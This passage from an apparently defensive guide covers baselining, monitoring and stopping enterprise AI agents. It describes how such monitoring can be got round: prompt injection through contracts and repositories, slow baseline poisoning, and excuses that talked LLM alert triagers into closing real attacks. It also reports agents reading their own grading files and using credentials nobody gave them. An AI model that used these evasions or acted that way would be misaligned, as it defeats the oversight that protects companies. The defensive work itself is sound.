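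*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes how Salesforce monitors the agents that its customers build. According to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a set of notes on this work, Salesforce found that counts of the tables, columns and records an agent touched were more useful than a score for the complexity of its database queries. The complexity score was misleading because agents write their own queries, and a complicated one mostly reflects how the agent works.

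The company should collect these measurements outside the agent where it can. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that an agent's own log contains only what the agent reports about itself. The paper's system runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the programs, files and network addresses it actually uses.

### First-seen pairs and unusual volumes

The simplest learned baseline is a list of pairs. If *S* is the set of all pairs of agent and resource in past records, the system flags a new action by agent *a* on resource *r* when

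(*a*, *r*) ∉ *S*

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses such pairs to monitor simulated employees and services for events like a person opening an application for the first time. The invoice agent's first attempt to read the payroll database would stand out in the same way.

The pairs must not be too detailed. Every order is new to the agent once, so a list of individual orders would raise an alarm for each invoice. A list of bank accounts would raise one whenever the company takes on a supplier. Recording whether the account matches the one on file works better.

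A list of pairs also treats a resource that the agent used once as completely familiar. Ghantasala and colleagues add a rarity score for each value of a feature:

rarity = −ln((*n* + 1) / (*N* + *K*))

Here *n* is the number of times the value has appeared, *N* the total number of events and *K* the number of possible values. With 300 calls and five tools, a tool the agent has called 150 times scores 0.7, and one it has never called scores 5.7.

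For volumes, the usual measure is the *z-score*, the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

Z-scores work poorly for counts that come in bursts. Suppose the invoice agent prepares 40, 45, 45, 50, 50, 50, 55, 55 and 60 payments in nine hours. In a tenth hour it prepares 400, because a large supplier has sent its month-end batch. The mean is now 85 and the standard deviation 105. A later hour with 200 payments would have a z-score of only 1.1, so 150 false payments on top of the usual 50 could pass as ordinary. Even the hour with 400 payments has a z-score just under 3, a common threshold for an alarm.

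Ghantasala and colleagues use a more robust version when they compare a user with her peers, and it works for an agent's own history too:

*z* = (*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. In the example, the median is 50 and the MAD is 5, so an hour with 200 payments scores 20. The supplier's legitimate batch scores 47, so it would raise a false alarm every month.

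SecureAuth lowers the severity of an alert when the value is below the subject's own previous maximum. That would reduce the severity of some month-end alerts, but it would do the same for the hour with 200 payments, because the maximum is 400. Dividing payments by invoices works better here, because the agent should prepare about one payment per invoice whether 50 invoices arrive or 400. An extra 150 payments would raise that ratio at once. Where no such ratio exists, a company can compare activity with past activity under similar conditions. Canale gives each hour of the day its own baseline for some volumes, because nightly backups otherwise resemble data theft.

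### Unusual combinations and unusual order

A run can be odd even though no single measurement is. The invoice agent may sometimes read 20 orders, and it may sometimes make only one payment, but it rarely does both in the same run. An *isolation forest* can find such combinations. It builds many random trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a random value, and splits the past runs into those above and those below it. An unusual run usually ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical one takes many. The score is

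*s* = 2^(−*h* / *c*(*n*))

where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the run, *n* is the number of runs in each tree's sample, and

*c*(*n*) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

is the average for a sample of that size. With 256 runs, *c* is about 10.2. A run that takes four splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies.

The method needs no examples of attacks, but an analyst who receives a score of 0.76 still has to work out what was unusual. The method is also not clearly better than simpler ones. Canale found it the weakest of his behavioural detectors, and the detector Ghantasala and colleagues tested did slightly worse than two simple baselines.

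None of these methods considers the order of an agent's actions. For that, a system can estimate the probability that one call follows another:

*P*(*b* | *a*) = (times *b* followed *a*) / (times any call followed *a*)

Suppose that after reading the email, the agent searched for an order in 285 of 300 runs and passed the invoice to the clerk in the other 15. The probabilities are 95% and 5%. The agent never went straight from the email to a payment, but an estimate of zero would be too confident, so the system can add one to the count for each possible next call, as in the rarity formula. With five possible next calls, the estimate for a direct payment becomes 1/305, or about 0.3%.

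Canale's version predicts the next event from the previous two and raises an alert if the actual event is not among the ten most likely. It does not account for timing, so it treats a payment after one second the same as a payment after six hours.

Longer sequences of steps quickly become too varied to count. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reduces every step to one of four symbols, for planning, reading something new, checking earlier work and everything else. This makes patterns easier to find but removes most of the details that matter in a payment, including the recipient. The model itself labels the planning steps, so a security team shouldn't rely on those labels.

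*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) allows for harmless changes in the order of an agent's tool calls. It learns from normal runs which tools depend on each other and which can swap places. For example, an agent at a clinic can send a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The system then checks whether the steps make sense together. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check, even if the order of calls is familiar.

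### Counting runs instead of days

All these estimates need enough history. Ghantasala and colleagues use 14 days by default. The Salesforce notes give about the same period for a new agent, but also state that no published study has established the right length. Two weeks is a reasonable compromise for an employee, but the number of days is a poor guide to how much of an agent's behaviour has been observed.

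Suppose the invoice agent has completed 300 clean runs without ever calling the export tool. If it really calls the tool in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no call in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The agent could therefore still call the tool in about 1% of runs. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

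After 300 runs without a particular call, the upper bound on that call's rate is 1%, which would mean four calls a day at 400 invoices a day. A first call at that point is worth checking but isn't strong evidence of an attack. After 3,000 runs without the call, the bound is 0.1%, and a first call is much more surprising.

The same 14 days give very different bounds for different agents:

| Agent | Runs in 14 days | Upper bound for a tool it has never called |
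|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent, 400 runs a day | 5,600 | 0.05% |
| Daily sales report | 14 | 19% |
| Weekly stock check | 2 | 78% |

After two weeks, an agent that runs once a week has run only about twice, so the company knows almost nothing about how it normally behaves. A baseline should therefore become active after a set number of runs, however long that takes.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future ones. Three hundred invoices from the same haulage firm provide much less evidence than 300 from different suppliers, and 5,600 runs in the first half of a month contain no month-end statements. The company should count runs separately for each kind of task, and treat the first month-end as new.

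### Learned and declared baselines

Before an agent's first run, a company can also write down what the agent should do. Much of this information is already in the agent's registration record, tool list and task grants.

| | Learned baseline | Declared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| When it is ready | After enough runs | Before the first run |
| What it describes well | Volumes, cost and order of calls | Tools, destinations and who may give tasks |
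| Main weakness | It accepts past excesses as normal | It is wrong if its author forgets a step |

Declared baselines suit short tasks especially well. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses test tasks in which an agent makes only three to five calls, too few for a statistical model of behaviour. Its system therefore extracts a graph of the intended steps when a task starts and checks each call against it. To test a learned baseline as well, the researchers had to join 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. The detector began scoring only at the 20th event, by which time an invoice agent could have paid several forged invoices.

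Companies should use both a declaration of what the agent is expected to do and a baseline learned from its past behaviour, and compare the two. If the declaration includes a tool the agent has not called in 5,000 runs, the company can probably remove it. If the agent regularly reads customers' addresses and the declaration doesn't mention them, either the declaration is incomplete or the agent is reading too much. A company with only a learned baseline would miss this because it would count the reads as normal.

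### Whether agents are predictable enough

Salesforce notes that anomaly detection works best on consistent, predictable behaviour. According to the notes on its system, agents are more predictable than people because companies build each one for a particular job, so profiles of their normal behaviour cause fewer false alarms. The notes include no figures comparing agents with people.

*Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from the monitoring software vendor Exabeam, argues that two runs of the same workflow may produce "completely different sequences of actions." But it also recommends giving long-running agents ordinary user accounts, so that existing employee analytics can profile them without modification. That advice would make little sense unless agents' behaviour were at least partly stable.

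Both claims can be true, because they concern different features. The clinic agent may visit two departments in either order, but it uses the same small set of tools. *AgentSpy* gives some evidence that tasks leave recognisable traces even when the exact steps vary. Using only the commands, files and network addresses in each run, its system distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons.

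An invoice agent is probably more predictable than a clerk, who also answers the telephone and covers for colleagues. But a general coding agent may be less predictable than most engineers, since it can write a new program whenever the existing tools don't suit the task.

A company can estimate how often normal agent work will produce a new pair of tool and resource by dividing the number of pairs that have appeared in exactly one run by the total number of runs. This is a form of the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method. If six pairs have each appeared in exactly one of 300 runs, the company should expect about 0.02 new pairs per run. At 400 runs a day, that means about eight first-seen alerts a day from normal work, which an analyst could handle. At 0.5 new pairs per run, there would be 200 alerts a day, and the company would need broader categories or a different method.

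### User, agent and organisation

An agent's behaviour also depends on who is using it. Salesforce therefore combines profiles of the user, the agent and the customer organisation. If the clerk asks the invoice agent for 500 suppliers' bank details, the request may be unusual for her, the agent and the company.

A single event can cause an anomaly at all three levels. When the wholesale company buys a competitor, the clerk, the agent and the company all start dealing with hundreds of new suppliers in the same week. The Salesforce notes call an anomaly at all three levels "statistically near-impossible by chance," which would be right if the levels were independent. If each level then flagged 1% of normal runs, all three would flag the same run once in a million.

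Agents with several users are harder to profile. If the clerk often asks a shared agent for bank details and the warehouse supervisor often asks it about deliveries, both activities are normal for the agent, so the supervisor's first request for bank details looks ordinary. A separate baseline for each pair of agent and requester would show that the request is unusual, but this works only if the company's logs identify the requester. Splitting the records also leaves fewer runs in each baseline. An agent with 300 runs and ten equally active users has 30 runs for each user, which raises the upper bound for an unused tool from 1% to almost 10%.

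### Agents without a history

Exabeam warns that many agents run for only one operation and end before anyone can establish a baseline. A common solution is to attach the baseline to the agent's lasting identity, so that a copy that runs for ten minutes inherits the history of thousands of earlier copies. Sharif also proposes signed baselines that can move with an agent to another system.

A completely new agent can borrow from similar ones. For new employees, Ghantasala and colleagues mix a user's own baseline with that of her role:

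*b* = *n*/(*n* + *k*) × own baseline + *k*/(*n* + *k*) × role's baseline

*n* is the number of events observed so far, and *k* determines how quickly the baseline shifts toward the user's own history. The formula also works if *n* counts runs instead of events. Suppose agents built from the same template read an average of two orders per run, and a new agent reads five. With *k* = 100, the new agent's baseline after 25 runs is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 orders per run. After 400 runs, it is 4.4.

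The method also ignores first-seen flags until a user has a minimum history, because everything a new employee opens is new. This would be risky for an agent, which could take hundreds of actions before the flags took effect. The declared baseline should cover that period.

When an agent is compared with similar agents, an attacker would like his agent to join a group that normally exports a lot of data. Sharif therefore requires a recognised authority to sign each group's list of members.

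### When excess looks normal

If an agent has read customers' addresses since its first day, a learned baseline will include that access as normal behaviour. Limiting the baseline to successful runs isn't enough to prevent this. Among runs that passed every test, *AgentSpy* found that 18% included activity unrelated to the task, and that in 7% the agent had read the files used to grade it. Someone should compare the first few hundred runs with the agent's purpose before the company uses them as a baseline.

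Mistakes in the baseline can last. Liu and colleagues designed their system so that new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones. If one of the original runs contained an attack, the system would continue to accept its pattern until someone rebuilt the model.

An attacker can also change a baseline slowly, which is known as *baseline poisoning*. Suppose an attacker gets an agent that exports 100 customer records a day to export 3% more each day. No single day looks strange, but after 90 days the agent exports about 1,430 records a day. Sharif proposes keeping two baselines, one for the last 24 hours and one for the last 90 days. The daily comparison shows a rise of only 3%, but the latest figure is almost three times the 90-day average. If exports rose 1% a day, the latest figure would be only about one and a half times the average, so a patient attacker might still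 succeed. A declared limit of 200 records a day would stop both attacks.

Ghantasala and colleagues keep flagged events out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. This prevents an attack from being counted as normal behaviour while an analyst is still investigating it, but it doesn't help with activity that nobody flagged. Sharif accepts that his framework cannot detect an agent that has been malicious from the start and never departs from its baseline.

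### Planned changes and the AEBA draft

A company can make a baseline obsolete in minutes by changing an agent's model, instructions or tools, as Anthropic did with its incident-response agent. The monitoring system then has to distinguish a planned upgrade from an attack or a fault.

AEBA tries to solve this with signed records. The system that runs the agent records each action with the agent's name, the time, a sequence number and a fingerprint of the previous record, so a missing or altered record breaks the chain. New code, updated software and a new model version each require a signed *deployment event*.

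Suppose an engineer upgrades the invoice agent's model at 9:00, and by 11:00 the agent is reading three orders per invoice instead of one. A signed event at 9:00 probably explains the change, and the company can begin a new baseline. Without one, AEBA treats the shift as a possible compromise, because somebody may have replaced the model or another part of the agent without permission.

A deployment event explains the timing of a change but does not show that the new behaviour is acceptable. An attacker who controls the company's release process can produce a valid event for a malicious update. A provider may also alter a hosted model without telling its customers, and the change would then look like unauthorised drift. The draft's examples of deployment events leave out changes to an agent's instructions. A company that adopts the idea should sign those changes too, since one new sentence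 can change what an agent does.

AEBA also defines a score from 0 to 1 for how far each action departs from the baseline. The score combines the rate of events, their type, the choice of tool and the behaviour of similar agents, but each vendor chooses the weights. In Sharif's worked example, an online shop's agent usually makes payments of about $40, 95% of them through Stripe. A hidden instruction makes it attempt repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient through another payment system. Almost every measure changes at once, so the attack is easy to detect. A single false payment of $45 through Stripe would be harder to detect because only the recipient would change.

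The draft is an individual proposal from Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The latest version found dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Any company can apply the draft's central idea without the standard by recording its own changes and comparing them with its monitoring data.

After a planned change, the company needs a new learned baseline without a long gap in protection. It can first run the old and new versions on the same 300 past invoices, with the payments system disconnected, and examine the differences. It can then give the new version 40 of each day's 400 invoices, while the old version handles the rest for comparison under the same conditions. After seven and a half days, the new version will have completed 300 live runs. The declared baseline stays in force throughout, unless the agent's purpose has also changed.

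## Monitoring agents and staff for departures from the baseline

A baseline helps only if the company compares it with what its agents and staff are doing now, and if somebody acts on the differences. Security analysts usually do this, using alerts from the central monitoring system. They have time to read only a limited number each day, so they may miss a real alert if there are too many false ones.

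### What an agent's log should contain

When the accounts clerk prepares a payment, the payments system logs her name, the amount and the time. An investigator who wants to know more can ask her. An agent may have finished its run and discarded its working notes by then, so its log has to contain more. OpenAI lists the minimum, which for one payment by the invoice agent might look like this:

| What to record | Invented example |
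|---|---|
| Who started the work, which agent did it and for which task | The clerk; invoice agent, copy 3; invoice for order 7731 |
| The context and the policy that applied | A reference to the invoice file; "pay only the account on file" |
| The tool action and its destination | Prepare a payment, in the payments system |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | Allowed; no approval needed below $1,000 |
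| The result and its effect | $640 prepared for the supplier |
| A link to other security records | The identifier of the server's own log entry |

No single system records all the information needed to monitor an agent. The gateway that checks the agent's requests records what the agent tried to do and with what authority. The server records the state of the machine, and the software around the model can record the purpose of the action and the credential used. The log also has to show whether each attempt succeeded, because a false payment that the payments system refused is much less urgent than one that went through.

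A shared task identifier lets analysts join these records. Microsoft's Agent 365 logs each tool call with the agent's identifier, the tool's name and inputs, and the account. Trent, who writes a newsletter on Microsoft security, offers sample searches of these logs, one of which matches alerts to tool calls by account alone. If the invoice agent made 400 payments under one account, this search would attach all 400 to a single alert, and an analyst would have to find the right one by its time. Searching by task would return only the calls for the relevant invoice.

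### Microsoft's risk detections for agents

Microsoft's Entra turns such records into a risk level for each agent. Microsoft lists six detections:

| Detection | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent requests something it does not usually use |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach something it has no permission for |
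| Sign-in by risky user | The agent acts for an employee whose own account looks compromised |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns that Microsoft knows |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator has marked the agent as compromised |

Only the first two clearly depend on a baseline of the agent's own behaviour. The fourth links staff monitoring to agent monitoring. If a thief takes over the clerk's account and asks the invoice agent for suppliers' bank details, the agent may behave normally, and the warning comes from the clerk's sign-in.

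In May 2026 all six detections were "offline", meaning Entra calculated them after the agent had signed in. Microsoft says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports, compared with 5–10 minutes for real-time ones. In 48 hours the invoice agent could prepare 800 payments. Microsoft announced further changes to Entra in November, so a company should check the current list before it plans around this delay.

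A high risk level means Microsoft is highly confident that someone has compromised the account. A medium level means moderate anomalies with less certainty, and a low level means weak anomalies. The report on a risky agent lists any sponsors the company has recorded, so the analyst can ask the head of accounts whether the invoice agent has a reason to be reading contracts.

The analyst then has four main choices. She can confirm the compromise, which sets the risk to high, or disable the agent. If the activity was harmless, she can mark the agent as safe, which makes Entra less likely to flag similar activity again. She can also dismiss the risk, which closes the case but lets Entra flag the same activity next time. After an unusually busy month-end, dismissing the risk is probably better, because marking the agent as safe could stop Entra from flagging a later burst of false payments.

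### When a risk score blocks nothing

Entra blocks a risky agent only if the company has created a Conditional Access rule that uses the agent's risk level. Microsoft warns that without such a rule, Entra will record that an agent is high-risk but continue to issue the access tokens an attacker needs. The invoice agent could appear at the top of the report on Monday and still get a new token for the payments system every hour until somebody read the report.

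Microsoft provides a template for the missing rule. According to AdminDroid, which sells administration tools for Microsoft 365, the template starts in report-only mode, so it blocks nothing until an administrator switches it on. It applies only to high-risk agents and leaves out agents' user accounts, which a company using the template has to cover itself.

Entra can refuse the agent's next token as soon as the agent's risk is high, but with offline detections the risk may become high long after the first false payment. AdminDroid's description of the result as automatic blocking in real time is therefore true only of the last step, refusing the token. Any tokens the agent still holds from earlier have to be withdrawn separately.

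Microsoft's faster checks are in a different product, Defender. Microsoft (2026) described in January how Defender checks each tool call by an agent built in Copilot Studio before the call runs. If the call looks suspicious, Defender blocks it, tells the user and raises an alert. A preview that Microsoft (2026) announced in April does the same for calls that pass through Agent 365's gateway. Microsoft still labelled its protection for agents a preview in June.

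Here too, Trent explains, Defender's standard rule logs a suspicious action but lets it finish, and blocking requires a custom rule. Starting with logging is sensible because a wrong block could stop the company's payments, but someone still has to create the blocking rule later. The protection also covers only tools that the company has registered with Agent 365, so an agent that contacts the payments system directly would bypass it.

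Agents on employees' own computers need a different version of Defender's runtime protection, which was in public preview for Windows according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365*. In audit mode, this version labels a detected prompt injection "Informational" and doesn't block it, so an analyst who filters out informational alerts would miss the attack.

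### 200 false alerts for two real ones

Suppose a larger company runs 50 agents like the invoice agent, each with 400 runs a day. Of these 20,000 runs, two are harmful. A detector catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

real alerts = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

false alerts = 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, although the detector sounds accurate. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 17 hours a day to read. Catching every harmful run would add only 0.1 real alerts a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 180 false ones.

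The company can also require a second signal before it raises an alert. Suppose the second one catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. Or the company can check only runs with serious consequences, such as those that pay a new bank account, change a record or send data outside. Suppose there are 2,000 of these a day, including both harmful ones:

| What raises an alert | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
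|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, all runs | 1.9 | 200 | 1% |
| Two signals, all runs | 1.7 | 10 | 15% |
| One signal, consequential runs | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Two signals, consequential runs | 1.7 | 1 | 63% |

The rows with two signals assume that the signals' errors are independent. But a supplier's month-end batch might raise both the number of payments and the cost of running the model. If the second signal also flagged 30% of the runs that the first had wrongly flagged, there would be 60 false alerts a day instead of 10. Signals of different kinds, such as an unfamiliar destination and an unusual order of tool calls, are less likely to produce false alerts on the same run.

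Checking only consequential runs works only if the runs are sorted correctly. A run in which an agent reads confidential contracts but sends nothing anywhere would be among the 18,000 without an alert. The company should still log those runs, and it could have someone read a small random sample of them.

### Combining weak signals

Canale measured the same trade-off in a simulated company with 200 people, 23 services and about 415,000 logged events a day. He planted 26 types of attack, among them stolen sessions, misuse of emergency privileges and theft of data. He also added innocent activity that resembled them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an outage. For each method he asked how many attacks it would find if analysts could tolerate ten false alerts a day. (The simulation covers people, services and programs, but not AI agents.)

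| Method | Attacks found | False alerts a day | Attacks found within ten false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns of known attacks | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for the company's normal activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned signals combined across linked accounts | 71% | 19 | 71% |

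Baselines alone did badly, but they were among the signals that the better methods combined. Each signal has a score *s* between 0 and 1, which the system reduces if the rule behind it goes off often:

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

Here *f* is the number of times a day the rule goes off. The system then adds the weight *w* to the account's existing risk *r*:

new risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Suppose the invoice agent contacts an unfamiliar address, which scores 0.6 under a rule that goes off once a day and so gets a weight of 0.55. It then reads far more orders than usual, which also scores 0.6, but under a rule that goes off twice a day, so the weight is 0.5. The combined risk is 1 − 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.77. Canale's system raises an alert at 0.7 if at least two signals agree. If the second rule went off 50 times a day, its weight would be only 0.1 and the combined risk 0.59, so the system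 would not raise an alert. Risk halves every six hours, which stops unrelated oddities from adding up over a week.

The last method in the table also passes part of each signal to linked accounts and devices, so a strange sign-in on the clerk's laptop raises the risk of her account too. Removing these links reduced the share of attacks found within ten false alerts from 81% to 62% for attacks that crossed several systems, and barely changed it for the rest. Linking should also help detect an attack that begins with the clerk's stolen session and ends with a payment by her agent, because that attack crosses systems too. The logs would need to include the identities of both the clerk and the agent.

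Attacks are harder to find when there is more activity. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one combined method found within the same limit of ten false alerts fell from 62% to 32%. A company that goes from 50 agents to 500 can probably afford the extra computing, which cost very little in his tests, but not ten times as many analysts.

### Who closes an alert

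Many companies would like a language model to read the alerts first. Canale gave two Gemini models alerts, the events behind them, and the company's lists of staff and devices. The models closed about 90% of the false alerts, but one also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier steps had found, and the other did so for 17.

Attackers could make this worse. Text such as "ignore previous instructions" in a log rarely worked, but a plausible excuse, such as labelling a command as an authorised emergency repair, often did. Within eight attempts, an attacker who kept rewording the excuse got the weaker model to close 56% of the cases it had originally kept open. At the wholesale company, the excuse might be a payment note that reads "new account confirmed by telephone". People believe such notes too, but a human analyst can ring the supplier to check.

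The models did better with limits on their authority. In Canale's final design, every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to an analyst, and the model can close any other alert only if its stated confidence that the activity is harmless is at least 90%. With these limits, Gemini 4 reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 127 attacks that the system detected. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of 128. The first limit matters more because a model's stated confidence can be meaningless. For example, a smaller model that Canale trained gave 90% on every answer.

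Automatic containment was faster but less accurate than human review. It took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a person reviewed every alert, but it contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review. About 2 of its 16 daily actions disrupted legitimate work. OpenAI therefore recommends automatic responses only where the company has approved a limited action in advance. Holding the invoice agent's payments for an hour would be a good candidate, since a mistaken hold slightly delays some suppliers' payments, while a false payment may be impossible to recover.

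### From planted anomalies to a real company

Tests on AI agents look more encouraging. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues tested their TraceAegis system on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent. They generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs followed a sequence of calls the system had not seen, and the other half followed a familiar sequence that did not fit the request.

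Using the language model DeepSeek-V3 to make the comparisons, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs, while the same model without the learned rules caught 78%. For the purchasing agent, the figures were 93% and 76%. When TraceAegis did not split long runs into small units, the share of clinic alerts that were correct fell from 97% to 65%.

The paper does not report a false-alarm rate, but its other results imply that the two best models wrongly flagged roughly 3–8% of normal runs. That rate is tolerable in a test where about half the runs are abnormal. At 20,000 runs a day, it would mean 600 to 1,600 false alerts, well above the 200 that already seemed too many.

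Liu and colleagues also tested the system at a technology company, on an agent that checks code for security flaws. The company's testers planted 140 attacks on the order or content of the agent's steps, and TraceAegis detected 132. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. This test is better evidence than the generated runs because the agent was in real use. However, the testers chose the attacks, and the paper does not report how many normal runs the system flagged at the company.

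Canale's study shows that detection methods can perform much worse on real records than in simulation. He ran the same methods on 58 days of sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included attacks by a test team. Even with 100 false alerts a day, only one alert found any of the team's activity. Measured against the baselines, the attackers' sign-ins looked like the many legitimate ones in which somebody used a machine for the first time. The logs came from a single system, so the methods had little to combine. A company that records all its agents' tool calls should get better results.

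New kinds of attack caused a similar drop. Canale wrote ten attack types after he had finished adjusting his rules. His complete system found 88% of the attacks he had used to tune the rules and 17% of the attacks of the new types. His simulation also contained dozens of attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face, and every system in it kept perfect logs.

Planted anomalies can show that a detector recognises a certain kind of deviation, but a company has to measure false alarms on its own records. The wholesale company could run a detector silently for a month, including a month-end, and count the alerts. Someone who did not write the detector's rules should then plant a few attacks.

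### Harm that looks normal

A run can be harmful without being unusual. A fraudster might persuade the clerk to change a supplier's account on file, then send a forged invoice that quotes a real purchase order. The invoice agent would call its usual tools in the usual sequence, and the payment would be an ordinary size. No detector setting would catch this, because nothing departs from the baseline.

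*The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela's article for the security training organisation SANS, describes a somewhat different gap in detection. In his example, an agent summarises a supplier's contract containing hidden instructions to collect any credentials it can see and send them to an outside address. The user receives a good summary, and the security team receives no alert because the agent's identity, device and network address are all valid. Valenzuela calls the resulting logs "spotless". That would be true of sign-in logs, but a proxy that records every destination would show the outgoing request.

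He proposes checking every action against a declared baseline. For the contract agent, the baseline would list reading documents, drafting replies and returning summaries. Sending credentials to a web address is not on the list, so the gateway blocks it and raises an alert, regardless of what the agent has read. This catches even a first attempt, which Entra's offline detections would report later, if at all.

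Catching the forged invoice would instead require a fixed rule for new bank accounts, such as approval by a person. A detector cannot derive this rule from the agent's behaviour, but anyone who has worked in accounts would know to ask for it.

Some detection gaps need another baseline. In Canale's simulation, thefts of large amounts of data went unnoticed when they appeared in only one system's log. His hourly baselines for reading and copying data then detected 29 of the 39 cases with no extra false alerts. He designed them after seeing which attacks he had missed, so they may work less well against new types of attack.

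### Decoy credentials

Valenzuela's last line of defence is a decoy credential, also called a honey token. The company places it where an intruder might look, gives it no access to anything, and raises an alert if anyone tries to use it. No legitimate task requires it, so there should be almost no false alarms, and even one alert is worth investigating promptly.

Decoys work particularly well for agents, because an agent may try forgotten credentials that staff would leave alone. Suppose the wholesale company leaves a fake key called "payments-admin" in an old settings file. If the invoice agent loses access to the payments system and tries the key, the company learns that the agent will use credentials nobody gave it. This matters even if no attacker was involved and the agent was only trying to finish the invoices.

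The alert should trigger when the decoy key is used, not when the file containing it is read, because the nightly backup reads every file and an agent may search a whole folder for an order number. Valenzuela calls contact with a decoy an unambiguous sign of compromise or of an agent exceeding its scope, but he gives no measurements, and a capable model might recognise an obvious fake. Decoys also cannot detect misuse of the agent's legitimate permissions, so they would not have stopped the forged invoice.

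### Employees in the agent's logs

A company can record an agent far more completely than a person. It can keep every tool call the agent makes, but it usually has no record of a clerk's phone calls to suppliers or her reasons for doubting an invoice. Even if the agent has no privacy to protect, that alone doesn't justify keeping everything.

But the logs also contain personal information about staff. The clerk might ask the agent to finish her invoices by noon because she has a hospital appointment, and the security team's monitoring system then stores that message. Clinton notes that Claude Cowork includes the content of prompts in its log stream by default, whereas Claude Code includes it only if the company chooses. He advises companies to settle privacy questions before they turn the stream on. Deleting the prompts later would be harder, since they may already have reached backups and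 other systems.

Privacy law covers these records even though the company set out to monitor software. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to information about any identifiable person and gives health information extra protection. A company must have a lawful reason to process personal data, tell people about the processing and keep only what it needs for its stated purpose. Article 88 lets member states add rules for employees' data, so a company with offices in several countries may have to follow several sets of rules. Using the agent's logs to measure how fast the clerk works would be a new purpose that the company would have to justify separately.

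OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decisions that investigators need and limiting the content. For the invoice agent, the main log could contain the task, the tool, the amount and a pointer to the prompt. The prompts could go into a separate store that analysts open only during an investigation, and be deleted after, say, 30 days. An attack discovered on day 40 would then be harder to explain. Microsoft keeps risk detections for up to 90 days, and a company that handles large payments might reasonably keep the prompts that led to them for a similar period.

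The same care applies to any model that reads the logs. OpenAI warns that an agent reviewing evidence can itself leak private data. If an analyst's agent could search every prompt in an organization, read text written by attackers and send messages, it would combine the abilities that the organization tries to keep separate in its other agents.

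## Stopping, revoking and retiring agents

When the wholesale company dismisses its accounts clerk and closes her account, her work stops because she was the only one doing it. The invoice agent is harder to stop because it may be running as several copies and may have passed work to a helper agent. Each of these may hold tokens that remain valid after the program that requested them has ended.

### Stopping work and withdrawing access

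OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, because neither one achieves the other:

| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | The current run | Valid tokens, helper agents and queued payments |
| Revoke a token | Requests that use that token | The run itself, and any other tokens it holds |
| Disable the account | The issue of new tokens | Old tokens, and API keys that other systems accept |
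| Switch off the server | The programs on it | Copies on other servers, and payments already submitted |

Suppose one copy of the invoice agent is about to pay a forged invoice, and an engineer ends its run. The software that manages the copies may treat this as a crash and start a replacement, which takes the same invoice from the queue. If the engineer revokes only the payment token, the run continues and the model receives an error message, and blocked agents often look for another way to finish. The engineer should therefore end the run and revoke the token.

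An agent may also keep working in the name of an employee who has left, so the company should search for agents acting for her when it closes her account.

Revocation also comes too late for some actions. Zhou and Zhang point out that it can block a future read but cannot cancel a request that another service has already accepted. To cancel it, the company needs the other service's help, and not every service can cancel a request or report whether it went through. A bank may be able to stop a payment that is waiting for the evening batch or recover one that has already gone, but nobody can recall a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

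### The order of steps in an incident

OpenAI recommends removing the narrowest risky capability first, which lets useful work continue. For the forged invoice, the steps from narrowest to widest might be:

| Step | What the company does | How it confirms the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the task | Ends the run and takes the invoice out of the queue | The logs show no new calls for that task, and no replacement has started |
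| 2. Withdraw the task's authority | Revokes the task grant and its tokens | The payments system refuses a harmless test request with the old token |
| 3. Stop work passed to others | Ends the helper's job and holds queued payments | Each system that received work reports that it has stopped |
| 4. Remove the capability | Turns off payment entry for every copy | A test payment from another copy fails |
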